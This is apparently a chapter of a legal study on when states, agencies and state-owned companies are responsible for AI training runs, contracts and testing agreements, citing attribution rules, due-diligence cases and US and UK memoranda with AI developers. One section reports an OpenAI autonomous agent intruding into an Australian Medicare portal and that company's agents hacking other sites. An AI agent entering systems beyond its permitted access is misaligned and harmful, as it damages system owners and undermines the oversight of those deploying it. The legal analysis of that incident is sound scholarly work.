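A laboratory working under a defence contract is a harder case. If the contract requires a training run above the limit, the ministry has instructed the laboratory to carry it out, and the state is in breach. If the laboratory also trains an oversized model for its commercial customers, the defence contract does not make that run the state's conduct.

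Attribution is less clear when an AI agent does more than the ministry asked. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. But if the state has effective control of the operation, the conduct is attributable to the state even when someone ignores its instructions. A ministry that commissions a cyber-defence test and waits for the report is therefore less exposed than one whose officers run the agent themselves. This may give ministries a reason to supervise their contractors less.

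A company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the state owns the company. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981, did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because nobody had shown that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state where the state had used its control to achieve a particular result. If a government's representatives on a laboratory's board vote to turn foreign inspectors away, the refusal is very likely attributable to the state. A manager who turns them away to protect trade secrets may be acting only for the company. Whether the state must pay on a contract that the company signed is a separate question that depends mainly on contract law.

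World trade law offers a parallel. In 2011, in a dispute over American duties on Chinese goods, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization held that majority state ownership did not by itself make a company a "public body". It looked instead at whether the company had governmental authority. The ruling is only indirect support, because it interprets an agreement on subsidies and the United States has strongly criticised it.

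### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's autonomous agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI is an American company, but that does not make the intrusion an act of the United States. International law does not make states responsible for the conduct of every national and every company registered on their territory. The International Law Commission explains that this is partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

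OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and intruding into a foreign health portal does not exercise any public power that American law has given the company. Although OpenAI has done contract work for the US Defense Department, Australia would still have to show that American officials instructed, directed or controlled this particular intrusion, and nothing public suggests that they did. If the agent entered the portal without anyone at OpenAI telling it to, that raises questions about how the company supervised it but does not connect the agent to the US government.

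The United States could also become responsible by adopting the conduct afterwards. Under Article 11, conduct counts as a state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it. Iran did this when its authorities decided to keep the embassy and the hostages to put pressure on Washington. Verbal approval is usually not enough. If an American official praised OpenAI for disclosing the intrusion, the United States would not have adopted the conduct. If American agencies took over the agent's access and announced that they would keep using it, the United States would be responsible at least from then on.

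Even with attribution, Australia would need to identify an obligation that the United States had broken. Governments disagree about whether a state violates international law by entering another's computer systems without causing damage. France regards such an intrusion as a violation of sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has denied that there is a specific rule against it. If an American intelligence agency had run the agent, its conduct would have been easy to attribute to the United States, but the two governments could still have disagreed about whether it broke international law.

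### Harm that a state fails to prevent

A state can be responsible for failing to stop a private actor even when the private actor's conduct is not attributable to it. The embassy seizure was not Iran's act before Khomeini's announcement, but Iran had already broken its duty to protect the embassy. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without having to decide who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known of them and had warned nobody.

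Lawyers call the usual standard due diligence. *Bosnia v. Serbia* gives the fullest account of it, though only for the duty to prevent genocide. Once a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk, it must use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed. A state with more influence over the people concerned must do more. Serbia breached this duty because it had close ties to the Bosnian Serb leadership and did nothing, even though the killings were not its own act. The Court ordered no compensation for that failure because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have prevented the genocide.

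If a similar standard applied to AI agents, the case against the United States would depend on what American officials knew before the Medicare intrusion and what they did afterwards. A single unexpected intrusion would make a weak case. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into other sites too, so if the government required no changes and the same thing happened again, the government would find it harder to claim ignorance.

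It is uncertain whether states have a general duty of this kind in cyberspace. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer, but listed this as a voluntary norm. Many governments think customary law already requires it. The United States has said it does not see enough state practice to support such a rule. A treaty on frontier AI could settle the point for its parties by including a duty to prevent.

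The invented notification case also depends largely on treaty wording. Suppose the memorandum were a treaty between states A and B that covered military projects. If A's defence ministry, which funded the training run, knew of the dangerous capability, its silence would be attributable to A, even if the AI institute had heard nothing. If only the laboratory knew, its silence would not be attributable to A merely because the ministry funded the run. But A had promised to notify B "when a model shows" a listed capability, and a tribunal might well read this as a promise that A would make sure it found out. If A had promised only to pass on what its authorities knew, it would have a good defence.

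### Must states already regulate AI risk?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI, without any new treaty. They accept that scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but take the risk to be greater than zero. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. In their view, this is a general principle of international law that now extends to any threat to humanity's existence. They conclude that the principle, combined with the right to life in human rights law, requires states to regulate against the risk of extinction.

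Case law supports the part about the right to life. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in nearby slum housing. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires states to regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private, and that Turkey had failed to protect the residents. A government that received credible evidence that a particular model could help people make a biological weapon, and did nothing, would be in a comparable position.

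This reasoning is harder to extend to extinction. The Turkish authorities had a report about a specific site and an identifiable danger. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could lead to a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The survey shows that the concern is serious, but a court would probably want evidence about how the harm might occur and which measures would reduce it.

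The legal status of precaution is also less settled than the argument requires. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making it customary law, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact scope is still disputed. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as relevant to how much diligence a state owes, which helps the argument most where a duty of diligence already exists.

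Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, but that limit matters little for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including the state's own population. A bigger difficulty is that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on the right to life, binds the United States but not China, which signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. A duty under customary law could bind China, but other states would have to prove that custom covers this kind of risk.

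The argument strongly supports a duty not to ignore a credible and specific threat to life from a frontier model, but it gives much less support to a duty to adopt any particular rule. A state that requires laboratories to report dangerous test results could claim to have acted, and its critics would find it hard to show that the right to life required licences or a limit on training runs instead.

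### Finding out who ordered a training run

These rules can be applied only if someone can find out what happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six ways to check compliance with rules on AI training and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, which intercept data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and staff interviews.

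The technical methods are meant to establish which models, data and code a data centre used, and whether anyone ran chips without declaring it. Many do not yet exist in a tested form. Even if they worked perfectly, they would mostly prove that a prohibited run took place and where. The power readings would be the same whether a company acted alone or a general ordered the run. Evidence of an order is more likely to come from people, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three personnel-based methods as unclear. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

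Past cyberattacks support the same conclusion. Malik and colleagues distinguish evidence of whose system carried out an attack from evidence of who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. For NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, American prosecutors drew on reused code and shared infrastructure to support charges against six Russian military intelligence officers. For Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, the technical evidence is strong, but no record of who authorised the attack has become public.

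Malik and colleagues look for a record that identifies the unit or commander who activated the system, which is more than Article 4 requires. A state that can prove that a foreign military unit ran a prohibited model does not have to name the officer who approved it. Such a record would matter far more under Article 8, where a private laboratory did the work and the claimant has to prove that the government instructed it. The location of the computers is a poor substitute for such a record. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, warns that an operation's origin in government infrastructure is usually insufficient evidence on its own. A state-owned data centre, for example, may have rented its chips to a private customer.

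A claimant may not need direct proof. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because the direct evidence was on Albanian territory, out of Britain's reach. A tribunal might draw similar inferences if an undeclared training run used chips that the government had allocated and soldiers guarded the building. For the gravest accusations, such as genocide, the Court has demanded fully conclusive evidence, and it is unclear what standard it would apply to a secret training run.

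The home state's response to an inquiry may be easier to prove than its role in a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, or presume that a party that refuses is hiding a violation. If inspectors detect a prohibited run at a private laboratory and the government then bars them from the site, barring them is the government's own act, even if they never learn whether it ordered the run.

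## Who is bound when a public body signs a contract?

A state can breach a treaty through officials who never signed it. But someone who sues on a contract has to show which legal person made the promise, and that the official who signed had the power to bind that person.

Developers of frontier AI deal with governments largely through contracts and memoranda. A developer may let an AI institute test an unreleased model, sell a defence ministry access to a finished one, or rent time on a public supercomputer. If the public body breaks the agreement, the developer needs to know whom it can sue and whose money could pay the judgment.

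### Actual and apparent authority

An official has actual authority if the state or agency has given her the right to enter into legal relations on its behalf, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) explains. A statute or a cabinet decision may give her that right. She has apparent authority if the state or agency has led the other side to believe that she may sign. Her own assurances are normally not enough, because the impression has to come from the body she claims to represent.

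In 2013 Ukraine borrowed $3 billion from Russia by issuing bonds due in December 2015. Its finance minister signed the documents on the cabinet's instructions, and the parties chose English law and English courts. When Ukraine did not repay, the bonds' trustee, acting for Russia, sued and asked for judgment without a trial. Ukraine replied that under its own law it had lacked the capacity to borrow, and that the minister had lacked authority because the loan exceeded a statutory limit on foreign borrowing.

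In *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), the UK Supreme Court rejected both arguments. A state that the British government recognises has full capacity in English law, which its own constitution cannot reduce. According to Mayer Brown, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that the minister had no actual authority. They held that he had apparent authority, because Ukraine's president, cabinet and finance minister had all acted consistently in the lead-up to the loan. The trustee had no reason to doubt him, and the judges did not treat it as knowing about the borrowing limit or what it meant.

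Ukraine lost part of the case, but the UK Supreme Court allowed it to argue at trial that Russia had forced it into the loan by threatening to use force. The judges refused to let Ukraine rely on Russian trade pressure as a separate defence, since sanctions and embargoes are normal tools of statecraft. By a majority, they also rejected its argument that withholding payment was a lawful response to Russia's breaches of international law, which might matter between the two states but is not a defence in English contract law.

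American law treats people who deal with the US government much more harshly. In March 1945 a group of Idaho farmers applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with the wholly government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. They told the corporation's local agent that they had reseeded 400 of the acres after a winter crop. The agent assured them that the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted the application. Drought destroyed most of the wheat in July. The corporation refused to pay because one of its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. It had published the regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, seven weeks before the farmers applied.

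An Idaho jury awarded the farmers compensation for their loss, but the US Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four in *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). The majority accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the agent, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But it held that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent doesn't know it. Publishing the regulations in the Federal Register counted as notice to everyone. It made no difference that the government was operating through a corporation.

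Justice Jackson thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what the Federal Register contained, since a farmer who read it all "would never get time to plant any crops". The majority answered that Congress decides when the Treasury has to pay, and a local agent's mistake cannot change that decision. This is a strong reason for the rule, because officials could otherwise spend money that the legislature had refused. The result is also easier to accept for an AI company with a team of lawyers than for a wheat farmer.

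The Ukrainian and American cases seldom conflict, because one concerns a foreign state that borrowed under English law and the other concerns claims against the US government under American law. English law is also stricter about the British government's own officials. In *Attorney-General for Ceylon v Silva* (1953), a customs official had auctioned steel plates that turned out to belong to the armed forces. The Privy Council, then the highest court for many British territories, held that the sale did not bind the Crown because the official had no authority to sell the plates and could not give himself apparent authority by claiming to have it.

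American courts have disagreed about whether a foreign official's apparent authority is enough to bind the state. In 1989 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that an ambassador's apparent authority might be enough to hold Antigua to a bank loan. In 1997 a federal appeals court in California required actual authority before the holder of promissory notes from an Indonesian defence council could sue Indonesia. A laboratory that signs a computing contract with a foreign minister therefore has a better chance of relying on the minister's apparent authority in London than in San Francisco. Even in London, it would want the cabinet or the finance ministry to have openly supported the deal, as Ukraine's leaders did.

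### When courts look behind a separate body

Even a fully authorised signature may bind only the agency or state-owned company that signed, rather than the state, if that body has separate legal personality. The leading American case on foreign state bodies arose from a shipment of Cuban sugar.

In 1960 Cuba set up a foreign trade bank, Bancec, as a separate legal entity. The government supplied all its capital, took its profits and filled its board with ministry delegates, and Che Guevara was its president. The American bank now called Citibank owed Bancec about $193,000 for sugar under a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller). Days after Citibank received the request for payment, Cuba seized all of the bank's Cuban branches. Bancec sued for the sugar money, and Citibank asked to deduct the value of the seized branches from the debt.

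In *First National City Bank v. Bancec* (1983), the US Supreme Court presumed that a state-owned body is separate from its state. Without this presumption, lenders might refuse to deal with such a body for fear that the state's other creditors would take the body's assets. The Court held that the presumption can be set aside if the state controls the body so extensively that the body acts as its agent, or if respecting the separation would "work fraud or injustice".

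Citibank won on the second ground. Cuba had dissolved Bancec in February 1961, and any money recovered would have gone to the government or its central bank. If Cuba had sued in its own name, it would have had to answer Citibank's claim for the branches. The Court would not let Cuba avoid that claim by suing through a bank that no longer existed. It also refused to let Cuban law decide the point, because a state could then protect itself from foreign claims by creating new companies.

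The Court announced "no mechanical formula", which left lower courts much discretion. They later developed a list of factors, which the Supreme Court summarised in a 2018 case about Iran. A court considers how far the government controls the body's finances, whether it takes the profits, and how closely officials manage daily business. It also considers whether the government is the real beneficiary and whether treating the two as separate would let the government escape its obligations. In 2019 a federal appeals court relied on these factors to let Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, pursue shares that belonged to Venezuela's state oil company. Venezuela itself owed Crystallex more than a billion dollars for taking its gold-mining investment.

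English courts are more reluctant to disregard a state body's separate legal status. The US Supreme Court noted this in *Bancec*, citing a case in which a Polish state trading company failed to deliver sugar because the Polish government had banned sugar exports. In 1978 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let the company rely on the ban as an event outside its control. The judges would have treated the company as part of the state only on clear evidence that the government had imposed the ban purely to free the company from the contract.

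The Polish case should worry a developer that rents chips from a foreign state-owned company. If the foreign government orders that all advanced chips be reserved for its own laboratories, the company may be able to use the order as an excuse for not supplying them. The developer would have no contract with the government. It could recover from the company only by proving that the government issued the order to release the company from its contract, which would be very hard if the country had a genuine shortage of chips.

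### A trust that signed for Pakistan's pilgrims

Courts can also disagree about whether a state became a party to a contract that only its agency signed. In July 1995 Dallah, a Saudi company, agreed a memorandum with Pakistan's government to provide housing for pilgrims in Saudi Arabia. Pakistan's president set up a trust by ordinance in January 1996. In September the trust, but not the government, signed the final contract, which sent disputes between Dallah and the trust to arbitration. The trust ceased to exist in December, when the government let the ordinances that sustained it lapse.

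Dallah began arbitration in Paris against the government of Pakistan. The tribunal decided that the government was a party to the contract and in 2006 awarded Dallah about $20.6 million. Dallah then asked the English courts to enforce the award, while Pakistan asked the Paris Court of Appeal to set it aside.

Both courts applied French law. The parties' experts agreed that a person who did not sign a contract can be held to its arbitration clause if everyone concerned had a common intention, express or implied, to bind that person. To decide this, a court has to look at how everyone behaved when they negotiated, performed and ended the contract. *United Kingdom Supreme Court* (2012), a note on the case in the journal *International Legal Materials*, quotes the experts' statement.

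In *Dallah Real Estate and Tourism Holding Company v The Ministry of Religious Affairs* (2010), the UK Supreme Court found no such intention and refused to enforce the award. The government had signed the first memorandum, but the parties then deliberately replaced it with the trust. Its only role in the final contract was to guarantee the trust's loans, in return for a guarantee from the trust. The trust could own property and go to court in its own name, and it sued Dallah in Pakistan in 1997. Dallah's lawyers must have understood the difference between a contract with a state and one with a state entity.

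Three months later, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's decision, according to the law firm White & Case (2011). It found that the government had behaved as if the contract were its own and that the creation of the trust was purely formal. Cuniberti (2011), in *Dallah, Part 2*, traces the disagreement between the French and English courts to different readings of the same few documents. An official who also headed the trust wrote on behalf of his ministry to end the contract. The French judges took this letter as proof of the government's involvement, but the English judges gave it little weight because the trust had then gone to court in its own name. The French judges also relied heavily on earlier letters in which the ministry told Dallah how to publicise a savings scheme for pilgrims, to which the English judges gave very little weight.

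Cuniberti thinks the courts differed much more over the facts than over the law, and that the English judges should have given the tribunal's view some weight in such a close case. Wheal and Brumpton, two lawyers who wrote about both judgments, also found that the courts applied similar principles. The English reading fits the documents better, because experienced parties had named one body and left out another, and a ministry that supervises an agency will naturally write letters about its work. The best argument for the French result is that the trust ceased to exist when the government let its ordinance lapse. A government that can end its agency this way can leave the other side with nobody to sue.

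The same could happen with an AI data centre. A technology ministry might negotiate with a foreign developer for a year, set up a company to sign the contract, and then keep sending the developer instructions on ministry letterhead. A French court might find that those letters made the state a party to the contract, but an English court would probably find that the developer had contracted only with the company that signed.

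### Attribution does not make the state a party

Most investment tribunals have held that a state does not become a party to an agency's contracts merely because the agency's conduct counts as the state's own under the rules on attribution. Those rules determine who has breached an international obligation, while a contract binds only the parties who made it.

*Impregilo v. Pakistan* (2005) is the case usually cited. Impregilo, an Italian construction company, had led a group that built part of a hydroelectric project for Pakistan's Water and Power Development Authority. It brought claims against Pakistan for breach of the construction contracts and of the investment treaty between Italy and Pakistan. Under Pakistani law, the Authority was a separate corporate body with its own finances. The tribunal held that it could not hear the contract claims because Pakistan was not a party to the contracts.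 But it could hear claims that Pakistan had broken its own promises in the treaty, such as fair treatment, and for those claims the Authority's conduct might be attributable to Pakistan.

If a state computing agency stops supplying a foreign laboratory because of an invoice dispute, the agency may have breached its contract, but that is hardly a breach of a treaty. But if the agency cuts the laboratory off because the cabinet wants to drive foreign developers out of the country, the state may have treated an investor unfairly, whoever signed the contract.

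Some investment treaties contain an **umbrella clause**, in which each state promises to meet obligations it has taken on towards the other state's investors. Investors have argued that such a clause turns every breach of contract into a breach of treaty. Tribunals reached different conclusions in two cases brought by the Swiss inspection company SGS. In 2003, one tribunal held that the clause in Pakistan's treaty did not have this effect without clearer wording. In 2004, another held that the Philippines would breach its treaty by failing to meet a binding commitment, but left the courts named in the contract to decide how much it owed.

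Even a broad reading of the umbrella clause leaves open whose contracts it protects. In *Hamester v. Ghana* (2010), a German company had a joint venture with the Ghana Cocoa Board to run a cocoa-processing factory, and the two disputed the supply and price of beans. The tribunal found that the board was separate from the state and had acted in this dispute as a commercial partner, so its conduct was not attributable to Ghana. The tribunal also rejected the claim under the umbrella clause, because the clause covered obligations that Ghana itself had assumed, and the contract was the board's.

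Tribunals have disagreed on this question. In *Noble Ventures v. Romania* (2005), a tribunal attributed the contracts of Romania's privatisation agency to Romania for the purposes of an umbrella clause, although the American investor lost on other grounds. Its reasoning has some appeal, since the agency was selling the state's own property and a state should not be able to avoid responsibility by acting through an agency. But *Impregilo* and *Hamester* follow the words of these clauses more closely. A state that promises to keep "obligations it has assumed" is promising to keep its own commitments, and attribution does not make another body's commitment the state's own.

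The United States uses narrower wording. Its 2012 model investment treaty lets investors bring claims for breach of certain written agreements with a "national authority", meaning an authority at the central level of government. The agreements must concern natural resources, public services or infrastructure. A developer's agreement with a ministry to build a public power supply for data centres might qualify, but an agreement with a province, or with a ministry to test a model, would not.

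### Agencies that a state has designated

Many claims of this kind go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. Under Article 25 of its founding convention, ICSID can hear a legal dispute between a member state and a national of another member state if the dispute arises directly from an investment and both sides consent in writing.

An agency or a regional government can also be a party to ICSID proceedings if the state has designated it to the Centre and approves its consent to arbitration. Approval is not required if the state has told the Centre that it is unnecessary. Australia, for example, has designated several of its states. These conditions protect the central government from finding that a province has agreed to international arbitration without its knowledge. They also protect the investor, since a designated body cannot later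 claim that it lacked capacity to appear.

A cable television company had a contract with the administration of Nevis, an island in the federation of St Kitts and Nevis, that provided for ICSID arbitration. In 1997 the tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction over the administration, because the federation had never designated it, or over the federation, because the federation was not a party to the contract.

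Designation does not make the state a party to its agency's contract. If state B designates its computing agency and the agency loses an arbitration, the award is against the agency. The investor would have to show another reason for B to pay, such as a guarantee or B's own breach of a treaty.

Article 25 is also of limited use to AI developers because it requires an investment. The convention doesn't define the word, but many tribunals look for a contribution of money or assets over a certain period, with some risk. A developer that builds a data centre abroad probably meets that test, but one that lends an AI institute a model for three weeks of testing probably doesn't. There may also be no treaty to invoke. The United States has no investment treaty with the United Kingdom or China, so an American laboratory in either country would have to rely on a contract that provides for arbitration,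 or on local courts.

### Suing an agency and collecting from it

If a developer sues in its own country's courts, or in those of a third state, the defendant may claim state immunity. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 defines "foreign state" to include an agency or instrumentality, which must be a separate legal person and either an organ of the state or majority-owned by it. Both the state and its agencies lose their immunity for commercial activities with a sufficient link to the United States. Buying computing power is a commercial activity because a private company could do the same.

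British law gives agencies less protection by default. Under the State Immunity Act 1978, an entity that is distinct from the executive and can sue or be sued is immune only if the claim concerns its exercise of sovereign authority and the state itself would have been immune. A state-owned chip company that fails to deliver would rarely meet both conditions. China granted foreign states almost complete immunity until 1 January 2024, when a new law allowed its courts to hear commercial claims against them.

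The difference between a state and its agency matters most once a creditor has won and wants to collect. In the United States, a creditor with a commercial judgment against a foreign state can generally take only property that the state uses for commercial activity there. If the judgment is against an agency that does business in the United States, the creditor can take any of the agency's property in the country. An agency can therefore be easier to collect from than the state, if it has property to take. Property under a foreign army's control is immune if the army uses it for military activity, so a creditor could not seize chips from a military computing cluster.

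Courts don't always accept the legal form a state gives a public body. In 1994, an American appeals court held that Bolivia's air force was the state itself and not an agency, even if it could make contracts in its own name, because armed forces are so central to what a state is. Courts would very likely treat a military AI unit with its own legal personality the same way.

The US immunity statute determines whether a court can hear the case, but not which body owes the debt. In *Bancec*, the US Supreme Court relied on the statute's history to conclude that Congress had left that question to other law. A developer that defeats a foreign government's claim to immunity may still lose because its contract was with a state company.

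### What American AI companies have agreed with Washington

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, the announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, called them the first agreements of their kind between the government and industry. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic* (2024), they were to give the AI Safety Institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the center has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

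On 5 May 2026 the center announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that the center tests models before and after release, including in classified settings, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. The announcement does not identify the officials who signed or indicate whether a company that withheld a model would breach any obligation.

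The companies' duties may be light. NIST describes the collaboration as a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and the earlier agreements had a title that American agencies mostly use for non-binding texts. But a company that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed will want enforceable terms on secrecy. Federal law offers a suitable form, the cooperative research and development agreement, which the director of a federal laboratory can sign on behalf of her agency and which can bind both sides. Most likely, the companies provide access voluntarily under binding confidentiality terms, though only the signed texts could confirm that.

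Other departments take part in the testing without being signatories. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may join, and a task force of national security experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. The commerce secretary has made the center industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial models, but that coordinating role does not give it power to promise that the Pentagon or the Justice Department will leave a developer alone. If the center's director told a company that no other agency would ever demand its model, *Merrill* would make it very risky for the company to rely on that assurance.

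The companies have some protection regardless of who signed. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for any federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. It would apply to an intelligence officer who saw a model during joint testing as much as to the center's own staff. The Act prohibits unauthorised disclosure, but it would not necessarily stop another department from using lawfully obtained information for its own purposes.

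Purchase agreements have a firmer legal basis. In July 2025 the Defense Department's digital and AI office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These are binding, and because the department is not a legal entity separate from the United States, a company's claim for payment is against the United States. But the duties extend only as far as each agreement's wording, so a limit on the department's use of a model does not bind a civilian agency that buys the same model under a different agreement. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing terms for the federal government, arranged for agencies to buy ChatGPT for a dollar a year, but did not require any of them to do so.

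### The British memoranda

The British government makes agreements with AI companies mainly through published memoranda. The technology department agreed one with Anthropic in February 2025, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed one with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that July. A memorandum with Google DeepMind followed in December. The memoranda cover research with the AI Security Institute, the use of models in public services and possible investment in data centres.

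The government presents these documents as voluntary. The memorandum with OpenAI is not legally binding and does not affect later decisions about what the government buys. The two sides agreed to explore uses of AI in areas such as justice, education and defence, but the technology secretary did not oblige the Ministry of Defence to buy anything by signing it. Nor could OpenAI sue if the exploration produced no results.

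Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal personality, so a binding confidentiality agreement that an official signed for it would normally bind the Crown, or the secretary of state on the Crown's behalf. Standard government contracts allow the department that signs them to share a supplier's confidential information with other central government bodies. A contract on these terms might let the Home Office see a developer's test data, even if the developer had assumed that only the institute would see it.

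Public computing power often comes from a legal person other than the government that funds it. Isambard-AI, one of Britain's most powerful supercomputers, is part of a government-funded national programme, but the University of Bristol hosts and runs it. In the United States, private contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. A company that rents time on such a machine should check whether its contract is with the government, the university or the contractor, because the government does not become a party just by funding the machine.

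| Agreement | Who signed for the public side | Binding? | Other departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024, since renegotiated | The US AI Safety Institute | Unclear; originally memoranda | No known duty |
| US center with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | The center; NIST names no official | Unclear | May join the tests; no known duty |
| Pentagon with four developers, 2025 | The department's digital and AI office | Yes | Outside its terms, though the United States is the party |
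| United Kingdom with OpenAI, 2025 | The technology secretary | No | No duty to buy or to share |

### When the government's other powers get in the way

Even a binding contract with the state itself may not restrain every department. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant had bought silk from the army's surplus stores. Another government agency, which was then running the railways, stopped freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his goods arrived. The US Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a seller for what it did as a sovereign, so long as the measure was public and general. If a federal laboratory had promised a developer computing time and the federal government then rationed electricity for all data centres, the developer would probably have no claim. Its claim would be much stronger if the order had singled out its contract.

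An English judge went further in 1921, holding that the Crown cannot use a contract to limit its freedom to act in matters that concern the welfare of the state. During the First World War, British officials had promised the Swedish owners of a ship, the *Amphitrite*, that it could leave port again if it brought an approved cargo. It did, but the government detained it anyway, and the judge ruled that the promise was unenforceable. Lawyers have criticised the decision ever since, and it does not excuse the government from ordinary commercial debts. But a British promise never to seize or inspect a particular AI model might also be unenforceable, because it would resemble the promise to the shipowners.

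### A model lent for testing

Suppose a developer lends an unreleased model to the AI institutes of states A and B. Each institute signs a binding contract to use the model only for safety tests. A's institute is part of the technology ministry, while B's has separate legal personality. In both states, the defence ministry obtains a copy and adapts the model for its own cyber operations.

In state A, the developer's contract is with the state. If it limits what "the government" may do with the model, the defence ministry's use is a breach and the state has to pay. If it limits only what "the institute" may do, the developer has to argue that the institute broke its promise by letting the ministry get the copy. That claim is good if the institute handed the model over, but much weaker if the ministry took it under a statutory power.

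In state B, the developer can sue the institute, which may have little money. The defence ministry made no contract with the developer, so to recover from the state, the developer would need to show that the institute was the ministry's agent or that respecting its separate status would be unjust. It would be hard to persuade an English court of either. An investment treaty might help if the developer had an investment in B, since the ministry's conduct counts as the state's and taking a valuable trade secret may amount to expropriation. A developer that had only sent the model over the internet for a few weeks of tests would struggle to show that it had an investment there.

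## How can an AI agreement be written so that it reaches the bodies that matter?

Governments can largely settle whom an agreement binds by wording it carefully before they sign, as the invented notification case shows. State A's AI institute had promised to warn state B's digital ministry of dangerous capabilities within 48 hours, but B heard nothing about one that appeared in a private laboratory's defence-funded training run. Suppose the laboratory told the defence ministry the same day, but neither told the institute.

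### The same silence under four texts

| Text | Who is bound | Breach? | What B can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum declared non-binding | No one in law | No | Nothing in law; it can ask for an explanation |
| Agency-level text, silent on its status | Possibly no one, possibly the institute or state A | Unlikely | Probably nothing |
| Treaty between governments that excludes defence | State A, except in defence matters | Probably not | At most, a ruling on whether the exclusion applies |
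| Treaty covering all organs and anyone acting for them | State A, including its defence ministry | Yes | The warning, assurances, and compensation for losses it can prove |

If the memorandum contains a clause denying it legal force, B can complain or stop sending its own warnings. Accusing the institute of breaking even a political promise would be a little unfair, because nobody had told it about the capability. B's stronger complaint is against A, for letting one office make a promise that depended on information held by others. If the model later causes damage in B, B may have a claim under other rules, such as a duty to prevent serious harm, but not under the memorandum.

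Now suppose that the institute and the digital ministry sign in their own names, write that each "will notify" the other, and leave out any clause on legal status. B then has to prove that the two sides meant to be legally bound and that the institute's director had authority to commit A. Even if B proves both, A can reply, probably successfully, that "each" refers to the two signatories, so the institute promised only to pass on what it knew itself. B would have a stronger case if A's law treated an agency's binding agreement as the country's own, as American regulations do, but even then, the promise binding the whole state could cover only what one office will do.

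A treaty between the two governments avoids the dispute about authority. But if it excludes "matters relating to national defence", as the Council of Europe's convention does, A has probably committed no breach. The defence ministry paid for the run, presumably for military purposes, and it makes no difference that civilians at a private laboratory did the work. B's best chance is if the model also has a civilian use. If the laboratory kept a copy to sell to banks, for example, B could argue that the exclusion no longer covered that copy and that A should have sent a warning about it. An exclusion for "the armed forces", by contrast, would not obviously cover a private laboratory, or even the civilian officials of a defence ministry.

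Under a treaty that covers all organs of the state and "any person acting for them", A is in breach, because its defence ministry knew of the capability and let 48 hours pass. B can demand the warning, however late, and an assurance that A will change its procedures. To obtain compensation, B would have to show that it could have used a timely warning to prevent a loss, for instance by securing hospital networks before an attack. B can take A to a court or tribunal only if both states have accepted that body's jurisdiction. If they have not, B may still withhold its own warnings for a time, but it must first call on A to comply.

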